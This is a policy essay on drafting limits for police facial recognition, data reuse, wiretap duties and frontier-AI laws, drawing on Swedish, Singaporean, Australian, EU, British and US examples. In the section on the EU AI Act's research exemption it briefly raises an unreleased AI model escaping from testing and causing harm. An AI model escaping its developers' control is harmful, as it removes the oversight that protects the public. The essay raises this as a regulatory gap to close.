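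The ministry's memorandum had also concluded that a prosecutor who leads an investigation is not independent of the police. It would have had a court decide requests made to carry out sentences as well as those made in criminal investigations. The final law gave the sentence cases to prosecutors. It tightened the suspicion requirement to "reasonable" suspicion, though the Greens wanted the higher Swedish standard of probable cause.

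If an act sets minimum conditions for national laws, its drafters can counter this use of the text by adding one sentence: "The absence of a safeguard from this article is not a reason to omit it from national law." Article 5 allows states to adopt stricter laws but gives them no reason to do so.

### Other member states

A state can decline the exceptions by doing nothing, so refusals are hard to count. Permissions are easier to trace, because a state must notify the Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them. In July 2026, Finland's government was consulting on a draft about remote biometric identification, according to its project register, Hankeikkuna (2026). France's 2023 law on AI video analysis at large events excludes facial recognition, so it does not depend on Article 5.

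In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies. Attending a march is not on the EU's offence list, so whether the EU ban applied depended largely on whether police compared the faces live or afterwards.

Ireland's parliament has been debating a bill on searches of recorded footage. A legal expert and civil rights campaigners have said that the bill lacks legal clarity and could conflict with the AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*. The Act's recitals explain that Denmark is not bound by the ban on live identification by police, and Ireland only in part, because both countries have special positions in the EU treaties on police and justice matters.

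### Uses that the AI Act regulates without permitting

Most police AI falls under the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which Article 5 does not ban. Providers and users of these systems must meet conditions such as risk management, testing, logging and human oversight, but meeting them does not by itself make a system lawful to use. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) states in Recital 63 that classifying a system as high-risk does not indicate that its use is lawful under other EU or national law, and mentions lie detectors as an example.

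That is a non-authorization clause, but it is in a recital, which only guides interpretation and cannot override an article. Two other provisions support it. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, covers biometrics and law enforcement only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other law, and Article 2 leaves EU data protection law unaffected apart from specific exceptions. A national drafter should put the whole clause in the operative text.

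Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains how the law distinguishes live identification from searches of recorded footage. A live system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay, while a "post" system searches previously collected material. The definition of live use includes short delays, to stop police from evading the ban by waiting, but doesn't specify how many minutes count as short.

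Article 26 requires police to get approval to search recorded footage for a suspect or convicted person, either before the search or within 48 hours of it. They do not need approval for the initial identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, which is probably the most common kind of search. The article forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person, but it does not limit searches to listed offences or to offences with a minimum sentence. If national law allows it, police can therefore search recorded footage to investigate a minor theft, though they could not search live footage for that purpose.

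Sweden's 2026 law does not cover recorded footage. The prosecutors pointed out that police already search such footage under existing law, but the government has prepared a further bill on AI searches by police and customs officers in Regeringskansliet's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025). Anyone assessing the 2026 law should read it together with this bill, because police who cannot search for a person live may still be able to find that person in recorded footage an hour later.

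The ban on emotion recognition is narrower. Article 5 forbids systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describes other uses as high-risk, and its law enforcement examples include lie detectors and emotion screening at big events. It also repeats the AI Act's "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems. Those concerns led to a ban only where an employer or school has power over the person, although police have at least as much power over a suspect. Because the ban covers only two settings, a police lawyer could argue that the EU accepted the others, but recital 63 answers that argument.

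The AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for national security. Sweden's law likewise applies to the Security Service only when it fights crime that does not concern national security, so neither the EU ban nor the Swedish conditions cover the rest of its work. Other Swedish law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to that work. Virginia's 2021 ban left a similar gap by omitting the State Police.

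### Safeguards that start after the permission

The conditions in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. The high-risk requirements were due to follow on 2 August 2026, a month after Sweden's law took effect. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including law enforcement, the example National Law Review gives. Swedish police can therefore use live identification for 17 months, instead of one, before the high-risk requirements apply.

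The delayed rules require providers of face-search systems to test accuracy, use suitable data and build in logging. They also require at least two people to check a match separately before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt police from this. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. The approval rule for recorded footage is in the same part of the AI Act, so it is also postponed to December 2027.

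A second provision can lengthen the gap. Systems already on the market or in use before the new date need to comply only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. The 2030 deadline is unchanged, but more systems now qualify for it. The Omnibus also explains that if one unit of a model was on the market before the new date, later units of the same model qualify too. A police force could buy a system in 2028 and run it until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the manufacturer had sold the same model before December 2027.

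The EU delayed the requirements because technical standards and the national bodies that would assess compliance were late, which would have raised costs. That may justify giving a company more time to certify recruitment software, but it is a weaker reason for letting police use live identification in the meantime. The EU could have kept the original date for that one use.

Swedish legislators had relied on some of the delayed safeguards. The government cited the high-risk requirements when it argued that its bill respected fundamental rights. When the Left Party and the Greens asked for continuous testing and outside review, Justitieutskottet pointed to the regulatory sandboxes that the AI Act requires states to set up, where developers can test systems under supervision. The Omnibus also postponed the deadline for setting up the sandboxes by a year, to August 2027. The committee could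 have anticipated this change, because the EU's data protection bodies had published an opinion on the Omnibus proposal in January 2026, four months before the committee reported.

Other safeguards did start on time. Swedish police need a permit from the first day and must assess the effect on rights before first use. Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), a government ordinance, requires them to report every use to the privacy authority. The duty to register is in a separate Act, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2026:806) om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning* (2026), which takes effect on a day the government decides. Article 5 requires registration regardless, but the Swedish law in force does not include that requirement.

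A drafter can tie the permission to the safeguards with a condition: "No authority may approve a use under this section until sections 8 to 27 apply to the system." If the legislature later delays the safeguards, it delays the permission too. The condition also gives an agency that wants the power a reason to help finish the standards.

### The case for a common limit

Defenders of Article 5 can point out that before it, member states had no common limit on live identification. EU data protection law already required police to show that processing biometric data was strictly necessary and had a basis in law, but it did not give a closed list of purposes or require a judge's approval for each use. Without Article 5, Sweden's government could have proposed a law allowing live identification for any serious crime, with approval by a police chief. Åberg's memorandum treated the EU text as a ceiling,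 and the prosecutors accepted that too, although they wanted fewer procedures.

Friedman wants American police to need a legislature's vote before they use the technology. Article 5 also makes that the default across most of Europe. His prediction held in Sweden, where the ban gave the government a reason to seek a statute, and the statute came with conditions.

The ban also remains in force if the permission ends. If the Riksdag repealed its law, Article 5 would again prohibit Swedish police from the uses that law permits. Virginia's State Police were under no such ban when their permission expired. A legislature that wants to allow some uses can follow the European structure by enacting a standing ban and putting the permission in a separate law.

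The ceiling can move, since the Commission must keep Article 5 under review and the EU can amend it. The first amendment, the Omnibus, made it stricter by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. Unlike the three exceptions for live identification, the exception to the ban on child sexual abuse material applies where national law already recognizes a defence, for example for authorities that handle such material in criminal proceedings. Because it refers to existing powers and lists no new purposes, a government has much less to copy into a bill.

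## Confine data and systems to their first purpose

Article 5 controls when police may run a live search, but an agency that keeps the images, watch lists and software afterwards can put them to other uses. So after closing the exceptions in a bill, a drafter also has to decide what may be done later with the data and the system.

### When a change of use becomes function creep

Hundreds of publications a year complain of function creep, but nobody had analysed the concept before Bert-Jaap Koops (2021). *The concept of function creep* defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The system starts to do a different kind of work, but each step looks like a little more of the same, so nobody debates it. Koops argues that this lack of debate distinguishes function creep from innovation, which can change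 a system just as much.

Suppose a city installs cameras to count cars. It would be function creep if technicians started sending number plates to the police because the software already reads them. Adding cameras at more junctions would extend the original function, and a council vote to use the cameras to fine speeding drivers would change it openly.

Under this definition, a legislature can cure function creep by debating the new purpose and adding it to a statute, which makes the wider use lawful without stopping it.

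An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticizes Koops for treating function creep as an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect repurposing. If that is right, drafters have to write the limits before the first use instead of waiting for signs of creep.

Purpose limits do not catch the change described in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), in which systems keep the same overall role but shift clearly towards one side of it. A welfare system meant both to support claimants and to check on them might come to do mostly checking without any change to its official purpose.

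EU data protection law offers a starting point. It requires whoever collects personal data to define the purpose in advance and keep to it, as *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains. But it allows a new use that is close enough to the first one or has another legal basis, such as the person's consent or the needs of scientific research. The body that holds the data is usually the first to judge whether a new use is close enough. Two countries wrote tighter rules for their COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, but they made opposite choices about police access.

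### Singapore: a promise without a law behind it

Singapore's TraceTogether, a phone app and later also a token, used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, but not where they were. The device encrypted the records and deleted them after 25 days, and the health ministry downloaded them if the user caught COVID-19.

An opposition member reminded Parliament that the programme's privacy statement had promised the ministry would use the data only to trace contacts (Mothership, 2021). Another opposition member complained that ministers had given "blanket" assurances to the same effect (Lim, 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). The government also tied the easing of restrictions to a sign-up rate of 70 percent, which the country reportedly reached on 21 December 2020.

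Two weeks later Desmond Tan, a home affairs minister, told Parliament that police could obtain the data. Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code let them order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and no law exempted TraceTogether. The next day Balakrishnan (2021), the minister in charge of the programme, admitted in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." Three days after that, in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government acknowledged its error and promised a law.

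Parliament passed the law on 2 February 2021, a day after the government introduced it. The text is in the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021). Public agencies may use data that identifies a person only for contact tracing and for running the systems. Police may demand it only for seven categories of serious offence:

- the unlawful use or possession of firearms, explosives, corrosive substances or dangerous weapons;
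- terrorism;
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury;
- drug offences that carry the death penalty;
- escape from custody, where others are in imminent danger;
- kidnapping and hostage-taking;
- rape and sexual assault by penetration.

Several members asked to add more offences to the list, including "outrage of modesty", a lesser sexual offence, and crimes against vulnerable people. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, replied that the data would help to solve these crimes too, but that they were less serious than those in the seven categories. The list was thus under pressure to grow before the bill had passed, and the same kind of pressure lengthened the American wiretap law's list of offences for decades.

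People disagreed about whether the Act restricted or authorized police use of the data because they used different baselines. Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) described it as "formalizing legal powers" that the government had promised not to use. When a United Nations expert on privacy cited the programme as an example of "surveillance creep", Singapore's ambassador in Geneva denied it in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Singapore's reply to the letter from Special Rapporteur* (2021), arguing that police could already demand any data under section 20 and that the Act limited that power to seven categories.

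The ambassador was right about the law, and the opposition agreed. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, opposition leader Singh (2021) said he would have preferred the original promise, but his party voted for the bill because it protected privacy better than section 20 did. Users had signed up because of the promise, though, and the Act permitted a use that the promise had ruled out. By Koops's definition, the creep happened earlier, when ministers were promising one purpose while the law allowed another and nobody was debating the difference. The Act made the second purpose explicit in law.

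### Australia: a ban before the first request

When Australia's government released its COVIDSafe app in April 2020, it used an emergency order to bar police from the app's data. Parliament replaced the order with an Act in May, by which time 5.68 million people had downloaded the app, according to *Legislation passed to protect COVIDSafe app data* (Sarcevic, 2020). The Act made it an offence to collect, use or disclose the data for any purpose it did not list.

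| Point | Singapore, 2021 | Australia, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Contact tracing, and running the systems | Contact tracing by state and territory health staff, and the data transfers it needs |
| Police investigations | Seven categories of serious offence | None |
| Conflicting laws | The limits apply "despite any other written law" | The Act overrides laws that would allow a forbidden use |
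| Maximum penalty | S$20,000, two years in prison, or both | A$63,000 and five years in prison |
| The user's position | May refuse an order that breaks the limits | Must consent before data leaves the device for the national store |
| End | A minister sets the date, then agencies delete the data | The health minister sets the date, then the government deletes the data |

Tan defended Singapore's exception with the example of a terrorist attack. He said contact data might identify the other members of the cell before they struck again, and he doubted that any MP would refuse to give police the data in that situation. Singh had argued earlier in the debate that officers already had cameras, seized phones, witnesses and forensic evidence, and that police convenience was a poor reason to risk the trust that contact tracing depended on.

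Singapore's record gives the police argument little support. Police asked for TraceTogether data once, for a murder in May 2020, and obtained nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. They had not used it again by April 2022 (Shanmugam, 2022, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*). There was also no sign of the mass withdrawal Singh feared. Sign-ups rose from 78 to 80 percent of the population in the weeks after the disclosure, though Singh pointed out that this figure could mislead because some people kept the app but switched off Bluetooth.

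Australia's inspector-general of intelligence checked whether six intelligence agencies had complied with the ban. The *COVIDSafe Report* from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, summarizes the review of the six months to May 2022. The review found no evidence that the agencies had deliberately targeted, decrypted or used the data, but they had collected some of it incidentally while lawfully collecting other data. The first review had found the same, and a spokesperson told iTnews that this could happen when officers carried out a warrant (*COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*). Australian law permits such collection, so even a very strict ban let copies of the data reach agencies that had no right to use it. The reviews did not cover the police.

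The two records do not show that one clause restrained agencies better than the other. Police in Singapore could demand the data in a murder investigation but never did so after the Act. Agencies also had little reason to seek the data, which showed who had been near whom for a few weeks but not where. The comparison does show the value of setting limits early. Both governments eventually limited use by statute, but Australia's users knew the terms when they downloaded the app, while Singapore's learned them after three-quarters of the population had joined.

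Singapore also shows how long deletion can take when a minister chooses the date. The health ministry stopped collecting infected people's data in April 2022 and ended compulsory check-ins that October. By February 2023 it had deleted the identifiable tracing data, but it kept people's registration details so it could restart the system (Ong, *Opening Remarks by Minister for Health Mr Ong Ye Kung*, 2023). The government formally ended the systems only on 5 January 2024. It then deleted the registration details too (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024). Police are keeping the data from the murder case indefinitely, in case someone challenges the conviction.

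### Eurodac: new purposes by open vote

Neither app lasted long enough for a legislature to authorize further uses. Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, has run since 2003. Its first purpose was to show which country had to examine an asylum claim, by revealing whether the applicant had already registered in another.

In 2013 the European Union replaced the original rules with a regulation that, from July 2015, let national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, request comparisons with the database. A third version, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024), lists at least ten purposes. It entered into force in June 2024 and has applied since 12 June 2026, apart from one article that starts in 2029. Poland's data protection authority, UODO, describes the change in *The new Eurodac is coming into force* (2026) as a shift from a system for allocating asylum claims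 to a broader tool of migration policy.

The database also covers more people. It previously held data on asylum applicants and people caught crossing the external border irregularly. The 2024 regulation adds non-EU nationals staying irregularly, resettled refugees, people under temporary protection, and people brought ashore after a rescue at sea (European Policy Centre, 2025). States now record facial images, identity documents and many personal details as well as fingerprints, though the duty to collect biometric data from people under temporary protection does not start until June 2029. Police with authorization can use the database to identify suspects, offenders and victims of crime, according to Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU*.

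This case doesn't fit Koops's test neatly, because the change was hardly imperceptible. Legislators approved each step openly, and the title of the 2013 regulation even mentions police access. The result still fits the AI Now Institute's account, in which a database that can be used to answer one question will eventually have to be used to answer others. People who gave fingerprints to claim asylum in 2012 had no say in the change.

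Later legislators can rewrite a limit, as Virginia's did, but a drafter can make expansion harder by including this rule: "A purpose added to this list applies only to data collected after the addition." Legislators could repeal that rule too, but they would have to do so in public and explain why people who relied on the first purpose should lose its protection.

### Britain's DNA database: a limit that removed data

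Britain's National DNA Database shrank after a court ruling. Since 2001 the police had been able to keep DNA from anyone they charged with an offence, even if a court later acquitted them. Two people challenged this: a boy acquitted of attempted robbery at 11, and a man called Marper, whose harassment case prosecutors had dropped.

In December 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* that blanket retention of innocent people's records was a disproportionate interference with private life. The court distinguished a sample of a person's cells, which contains their whole genetic code, from a profile, the digital record that police derive from the sample and compare with crime scenes. It also noted the concern that legislators might later allow other uses of the samples. The main difference for function creep is that a laboratory can retest a stored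 sample for things nobody had in mind when police took it.

In May 2009 the database held 5.1 million profiles, and an estimated 800,000 of them belonged to people in England and Wales with no conviction, according to LCCSA's *Police to destroy DNA profiles of 800,000 innocent people* (2009). Very few people could get their profiles removed. In the year to March 2012, police added nearly 400,000 people's profiles and deleted 390 through the procedure for exceptional cases.

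The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 reversed the rule. Before its DNA provisions took effect on 31 October 2013, the authorities deleted 1,766,000 DNA profiles of innocent people, including 480,000 from children, Brokenshire told Parliament in *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report* (2013). The total was more than twice the 2009 estimate. The authorities also destroyed 7,753,000 samples they no longer needed once they had a profile, according to Parallel Parliament's *DNA and Fingerprint Databases* (2013).

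Police had argued for keeping innocent people's DNA because it might help solve crimes. In 2012–13, while officials were deleting the first million profiles, the share of crime-scene profiles that matched someone on the database rose to 61.4 percent, according to the UK government's *NDNAD Annual Report 2012-13*. One year's figure can't show what the deleted profiles would have added, but the database clearly kept producing matches.

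The contraction was limited. Police still keep every convicted adult's profile permanently, and they added 6,800 convicted murderers and sex offenders who had been missing from the database. The Act also set separate rules for keeping material on national security grounds, which are described in the first report (2014) of the Biometrics Commissioner, who oversees them. *Was this an ending*, a study of the destruction programme, argues that stricter erasure helped to secure the database's future. Legislators can use that argument to persuade an agency to accept deletion, since a database that meets the court's conditions is much safer from future lawsuits.

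### Five clauses

The evidence supports five drafting choices, some more strongly than others. The sample lines apply them to a hypothetical law that makes police keep an audit log of their facial recognition searches.

| Clause | Sample line | Best support |
|---|---|---|
| Closed purpose list | "Audit data may be used only to check whether searches complied with this Act." | Australia, which left police off the list from the start |
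| Override clause | "This section applies despite any other law that permits or requires disclosure." | Singapore, where a general police power defeated the promise |
| Criminal penalty | "An official who uses audit data for another purpose commits an offence." | Both apps, but weakly |
| Deletion date | "The agency shall delete audit data two years after the search." | Britain's DNA database, and the delay in Singapore |
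| No new purposes by regulation | "Only an Act may add a purpose to this list." | Singapore's schedule of offences |

The evidence is clearest for the override clause. Whatever Singapore's ministers promised about TraceTogether, section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code would still have applied, because it covered data of every kind. This can happen without bad faith, since the power may come from a statute that the system's designers never think about.

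There is little evidence that a criminal penalty deters misuse, because no misuse came to light in either country and so neither has tested the threat of prosecution. Singapore also frees people from having to obey an order that breaks the limits, so the person holding the data can refuse without first going to court. This safeguard is simpler than a criminal penalty and may work as well.

Singapore's Act is useful for the fifth clause because it lets regulations extend its protection but not weaken it. A minister can add another contact-tracing system to the protected list by order, but only Parliament can remove one or alter the seven categories of offence. By contrast, the British government's proposed framework for facial recognition would let ministers add technologies by regulation. Eurodac shows that reserving new purposes for the legislature slows expansion but doesn't prevent it.

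### A model trained on the audit log

Suppose the log records each photograph officers searched with, the candidates the software proposed, and whether the officer accepted or rejected them. An inspector can check it for misuse. The log also contains thousands of labelled examples of good and bad matches, which the software company needs to train a model. At first the model flags doubtful searches for the inspector. A year later the police use it to rank suspects, although no record has left the log and the model may contain no names.

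Singapore's wording would probably not cover this. Its limits protect only data that identifies an individual, and under section 82(9), anonymising such data does not count as using it. That rule made sense in a pandemic because it let researchers study how the disease spread. Applied to the audit log, it would let the company remove the names, train whatever it liked on the rest, and argue that the purpose limit had never applied. An exception for research, like the one in EU data protection law, could have the same effect.

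A better rule would treat AI models as the 2012 Act treated profiles in the DNA database. A model derives from its training data much as a profile derives from a DNA sample. The Act covered both samples and profiles. Destroying innocent people's samples alone would have left their profiles in use. A drafter can write: "Training a model on audit data is a use of that data. The model may serve only the purposes for which this Act permits that use. The agency shall delete the model, and have its contractors delete it, when it must delete the data."

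The drawback of the last sentence is that a model must be deleted and a new one trained every two years, even though a good model for spotting false matches might save innocent people from arrest. A legislature could let the inspector keep the model for longer if nobody else may run it, much as Britain let police keep the profiles of convicted adults. The rule also needs a way to catch breaches, because an outsider usually can't tell from a finished model what data went into it. If the agency and its suppliers had to list the training data of every model that police use, the inspector could check those lists.

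Even this wording would not cover the shift the welfare study describes. The model could still be "checking searches" after the company tuned it to approve matches faster instead of catching bad ones. A drafter can reduce that risk by naming the decision the output may inform, for example, "The output may be used only to select searches for the inspector to review." If police later want the model to rank suspects, they will have to ask the legislature, which can judge the proposal as a new power.

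## Check what the oversight duties themselves create

Oversight duties have by-products, such as an audit log that exists only because the law requires someone to keep it. If a law requires a company to give officials access to its systems, the company has to build a way in, which other people may find. A company that is required to follow a safety procedure can cite its compliance in its defense when a victim sues. These by-products rarely appear among a bill's listed powers, so a drafter has to go through the duties one by one and ask what each will cause people to build and what it will let them claim.

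### A duty to build wiretaps

The 1968 wiretap law did not require telephone companies to make tapping easy. A 1970 amendment let judges order a company to help with a particular tap, which was usually enough while agents could clip a listening device to a wire. In the early 1990s the FBI warned that digital switches and mobile phones would leave agents with court orders they could not carry out.

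The U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) required phone companies to prepare for wiretaps in advance. When presented with a court order or other lawful authorization, each company had to be able to isolate one customer's calls, copy them as they happened, and deliver them to a government site off its premises. The attorney general would publish the largest number of simultaneous taps that agencies might need in each place, and companies had to be able to expand to that number.

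The Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* describes the law as intended to preserve the ability to conduct surveillance despite new technology. That is accurate about the scope of surveillance, because agents needed the same court order as before, but their capacity changed. Previously they had a right to listen if they could find a way, and now every covered network had to be built so that they could tap it. It is hard to judge whether this was needed. The number of wiretap orders rose by about half between 1989 and 1996, before the duty took effect, so new technology had not stopped agents from seeking them, but those totals do not show how many taps failed.

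Congress also wrote limits into the Act, and several would suit an AI bill:

- The Act "does not authorize" police to require a specific design or to forbid a new feature.
- A company need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key.
- An order for dialled numbers alone may not reveal where the customer is, except as far as the telephone number shows it.
- One of the company's own employees must switch on each tap made at its switches.

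The first is a non-authorization clause, and together with the second it has left room for encrypted services that police cannot read.

Funding was another limit, as Congress authorized $500 million to pay companies for adapting their networks. If the government did not pay to convert equipment installed by 1 January 1995, the law treated that equipment as compliant until the company replaced or substantially upgraded it. Companies generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves, so the $500 million was a cap on federal payments rather than an estimate of the total cost.

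CALEA also contains a safe harbour, under which a company that meets a published industry standard counts as compliant. Anyone who thinks the standard deficient can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, to write a better one. The FBI asked for nine extra functions, and in 1999 the FCC granted six. In 2000 an appeals court struck down four of them because the FCC had not justified them properly, but it let stand a requirement to report which antenna handled a mobile call. The FCC restored all four functions in 2002. A technical standard meant to reassure companies thus gave the FBI a way to seek new capabilities without a vote in Congress.

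### From telephones to broadband

Congress exempted "information services" from CALEA, a category that seemed to cover internet access. But one definition let the FCC treat a provider as a telephone company if its service replaced "a substantial portion" of local telephone service and covering the provider was in the public interest. In 2005, at the request of the Justice Department and its agencies, the FCC used that definition to cover broadband providers and internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. It reasoned that broadband had replaced dial-up access over telephone lines.

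Universities, which opposed the rule, said that upgrading their networks would cost at least $7 billion, though much of a campus network probably fell under the Act's exemption for private networks. In *American Council on Education v. FCC* (2006), an appeals court upheld the rule because the FCC's reading of an ambiguous statute was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought Congress had plainly exempted internet access. American courts stopped deferring to agencies in this way in 2024, so a regulator would have a harder time winning with the same argument today.

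The claim to be preserving an existing ability is weakest for broadband, because hardly anyone had it in 1994. The drafting error was to pair an exemption with a definition that a regulator could use to narrow it. To make an exemption last, a drafter can add, "No regulation may extend this duty to an exempt service."

### Who else uses the access

Intruders have used intercept systems on both sides of the Atlantic. In 2005 Vodafone's Greek subsidiary discovered that someone had been tapping about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. The intruders had activated intercept functions built into the company's exchanges, although Vodafone had not bought the software to control those functions.

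In 2024 American investigators found that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telephone companies. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said the hackers had copied some information that police had requested under court orders. The hackers also took customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. China denied involvement.

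Public accounts do not show that the hackers got in through the intercept systems, and they could have stolen call records without CALEA. But the law required companies to put a system in their networks that handled information about police targets, and a foreign spy agency can use such information to learn which of its people the Americans have noticed. The rule that an employee must activate each tap restrains police and company staff but does little against an intruder who has taken control of the system.

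The FCC tried to fix this in January 2025 by ruling that CALEA requires companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. A new majority withdrew the ruling that November. Congress had specified in detail what companies must be able to intercept, but it described the security duty so briefly that two sets of commissioners read it in opposite ways within a year.

### How compliance becomes cover

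The legal protection a company gets from following the rules varies. Under a safe harbour, a court must treat a company that followed the stated procedure as complying with the law. A presumption of conformity has the same effect until someone disproves it. Ordinary American negligence law gives less protection, because obeying a safety statute is only evidence of reasonable care, so a jury can still find that the company should have done more.

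Preemption can turn a safety check into near-immunity from lawsuits. In 1976 Congress began to require federal approval for high-risk medical devices and barred states from imposing different requirements. Charles Riegel sued a manufacturer after its federally approved catheter burst in his artery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the bar covered his lawsuit, because a jury's verdict would impose a state requirement. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection sue the maker of a federally approved drug. The drug law had no such bar for prescription medicines.

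### The first laws on frontier models

The first laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly require developers to plan and disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and follow it, send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

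Developers could already train and release these models, so SB 53 authorizes nothing that was unlawful. Before the Act, it was unclear whether a company broke the law by ignoring its own published safety policy. SB 53 makes that a violation, which is a real restriction. But it also lets a company change its safety framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that weakens its framework can therefore say that it followed the statutory procedure.

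New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law and removed that prohibition, the only clause that could have stopped a release. The law, which takes effect in January 2027, still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

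The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from biometric identification. Providers must document their models and have a copyright policy, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also test them and reduce the risk. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that describes how to do this. Most large developers signed it, though Meta refused.

| Law | Provision | What it offers a company | Its limit |
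|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deemed compliance | Can meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated | Breaking the federal rule also breaks SB 53 |
| SB 53 | Good-faith exception | A defence for a false statement about risk | The statement must have been reasonable |
| SB 53 | Preemption | No new city or county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers | Other duties and remedies remain |
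| AI Act | Code of practice | A recognized way to demonstrate compliance | The code itself warns that following it is not conclusive evidence |
| AI Act | Harmonized standards | A presumption of conformity | Only for the duties that the standard covers |
| AI Act | Research exemption | No duties for research, testing and development before release | Does not cover testing in real-world conditions |

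None of these is as strong as the device makers' protection. The code of practice is the best model for a drafter, because it rewards a company for following good practice but still lets the regulator look further.

The research exemption is a bigger gap. An unreleased model can do harm if it escapes from a test, and it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as testing in real-world conditions. The 2026 duty in American defence law to assess major AI systems similarly omits those used only for research or testing, and those with fewer than 500 users a year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out in *The NDAA* (2026) that the omitted systems may be the most powerful and the hardest to monitor. SB 53 handles this better by requiring developers to report on internal use.

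The copyright duty in the EU's AI Act shows how a court can infer permission from a condition. Developers must respect the reservations of authors and publishers who opt out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. People disagreed about whether the EU's copyright exception for such mining covered AI training, but a duty to respect opt-outs makes little sense unless training on the remaining works is lawful. A Hamburg court used this reasoning in a 2024 ruling on a photographer's suit against LAION, a nonprofit that compiles image datasets. It did not need to, because it decided the case under an exception for scientific research. A duty meant to protect authors was therefore used as an argument against them, which a sentence in the Act leaving the copyright question open could have prevented.

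### Preemption and Anthropic's leaked bill

In the United States, the largest offer of legal cover is federal preemption of state AI laws. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have displaced them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors say would avoid a patchwork of state rules. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties varying by the developer's size.

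In October, Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would have let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have had to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

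Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would have preempted SB 53, RAISE and a similar law in Illinois. It would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

Whether Calvin is right depends on what the states would have done without the draft. The draft would have created an express federal power, which supporters could fairly call new oversight, but it would also have prevented state legislatures from passing bans and state judges from issuing orders under general law. If state courts would never have issued such orders, the draft would have removed little oversight. If they might have, a company would have exchanged an uncertain risk in 50 states for one federal procedure weighted in its favour.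 The draft also gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so with state laws displaced, only Congress could have tightened the rules.

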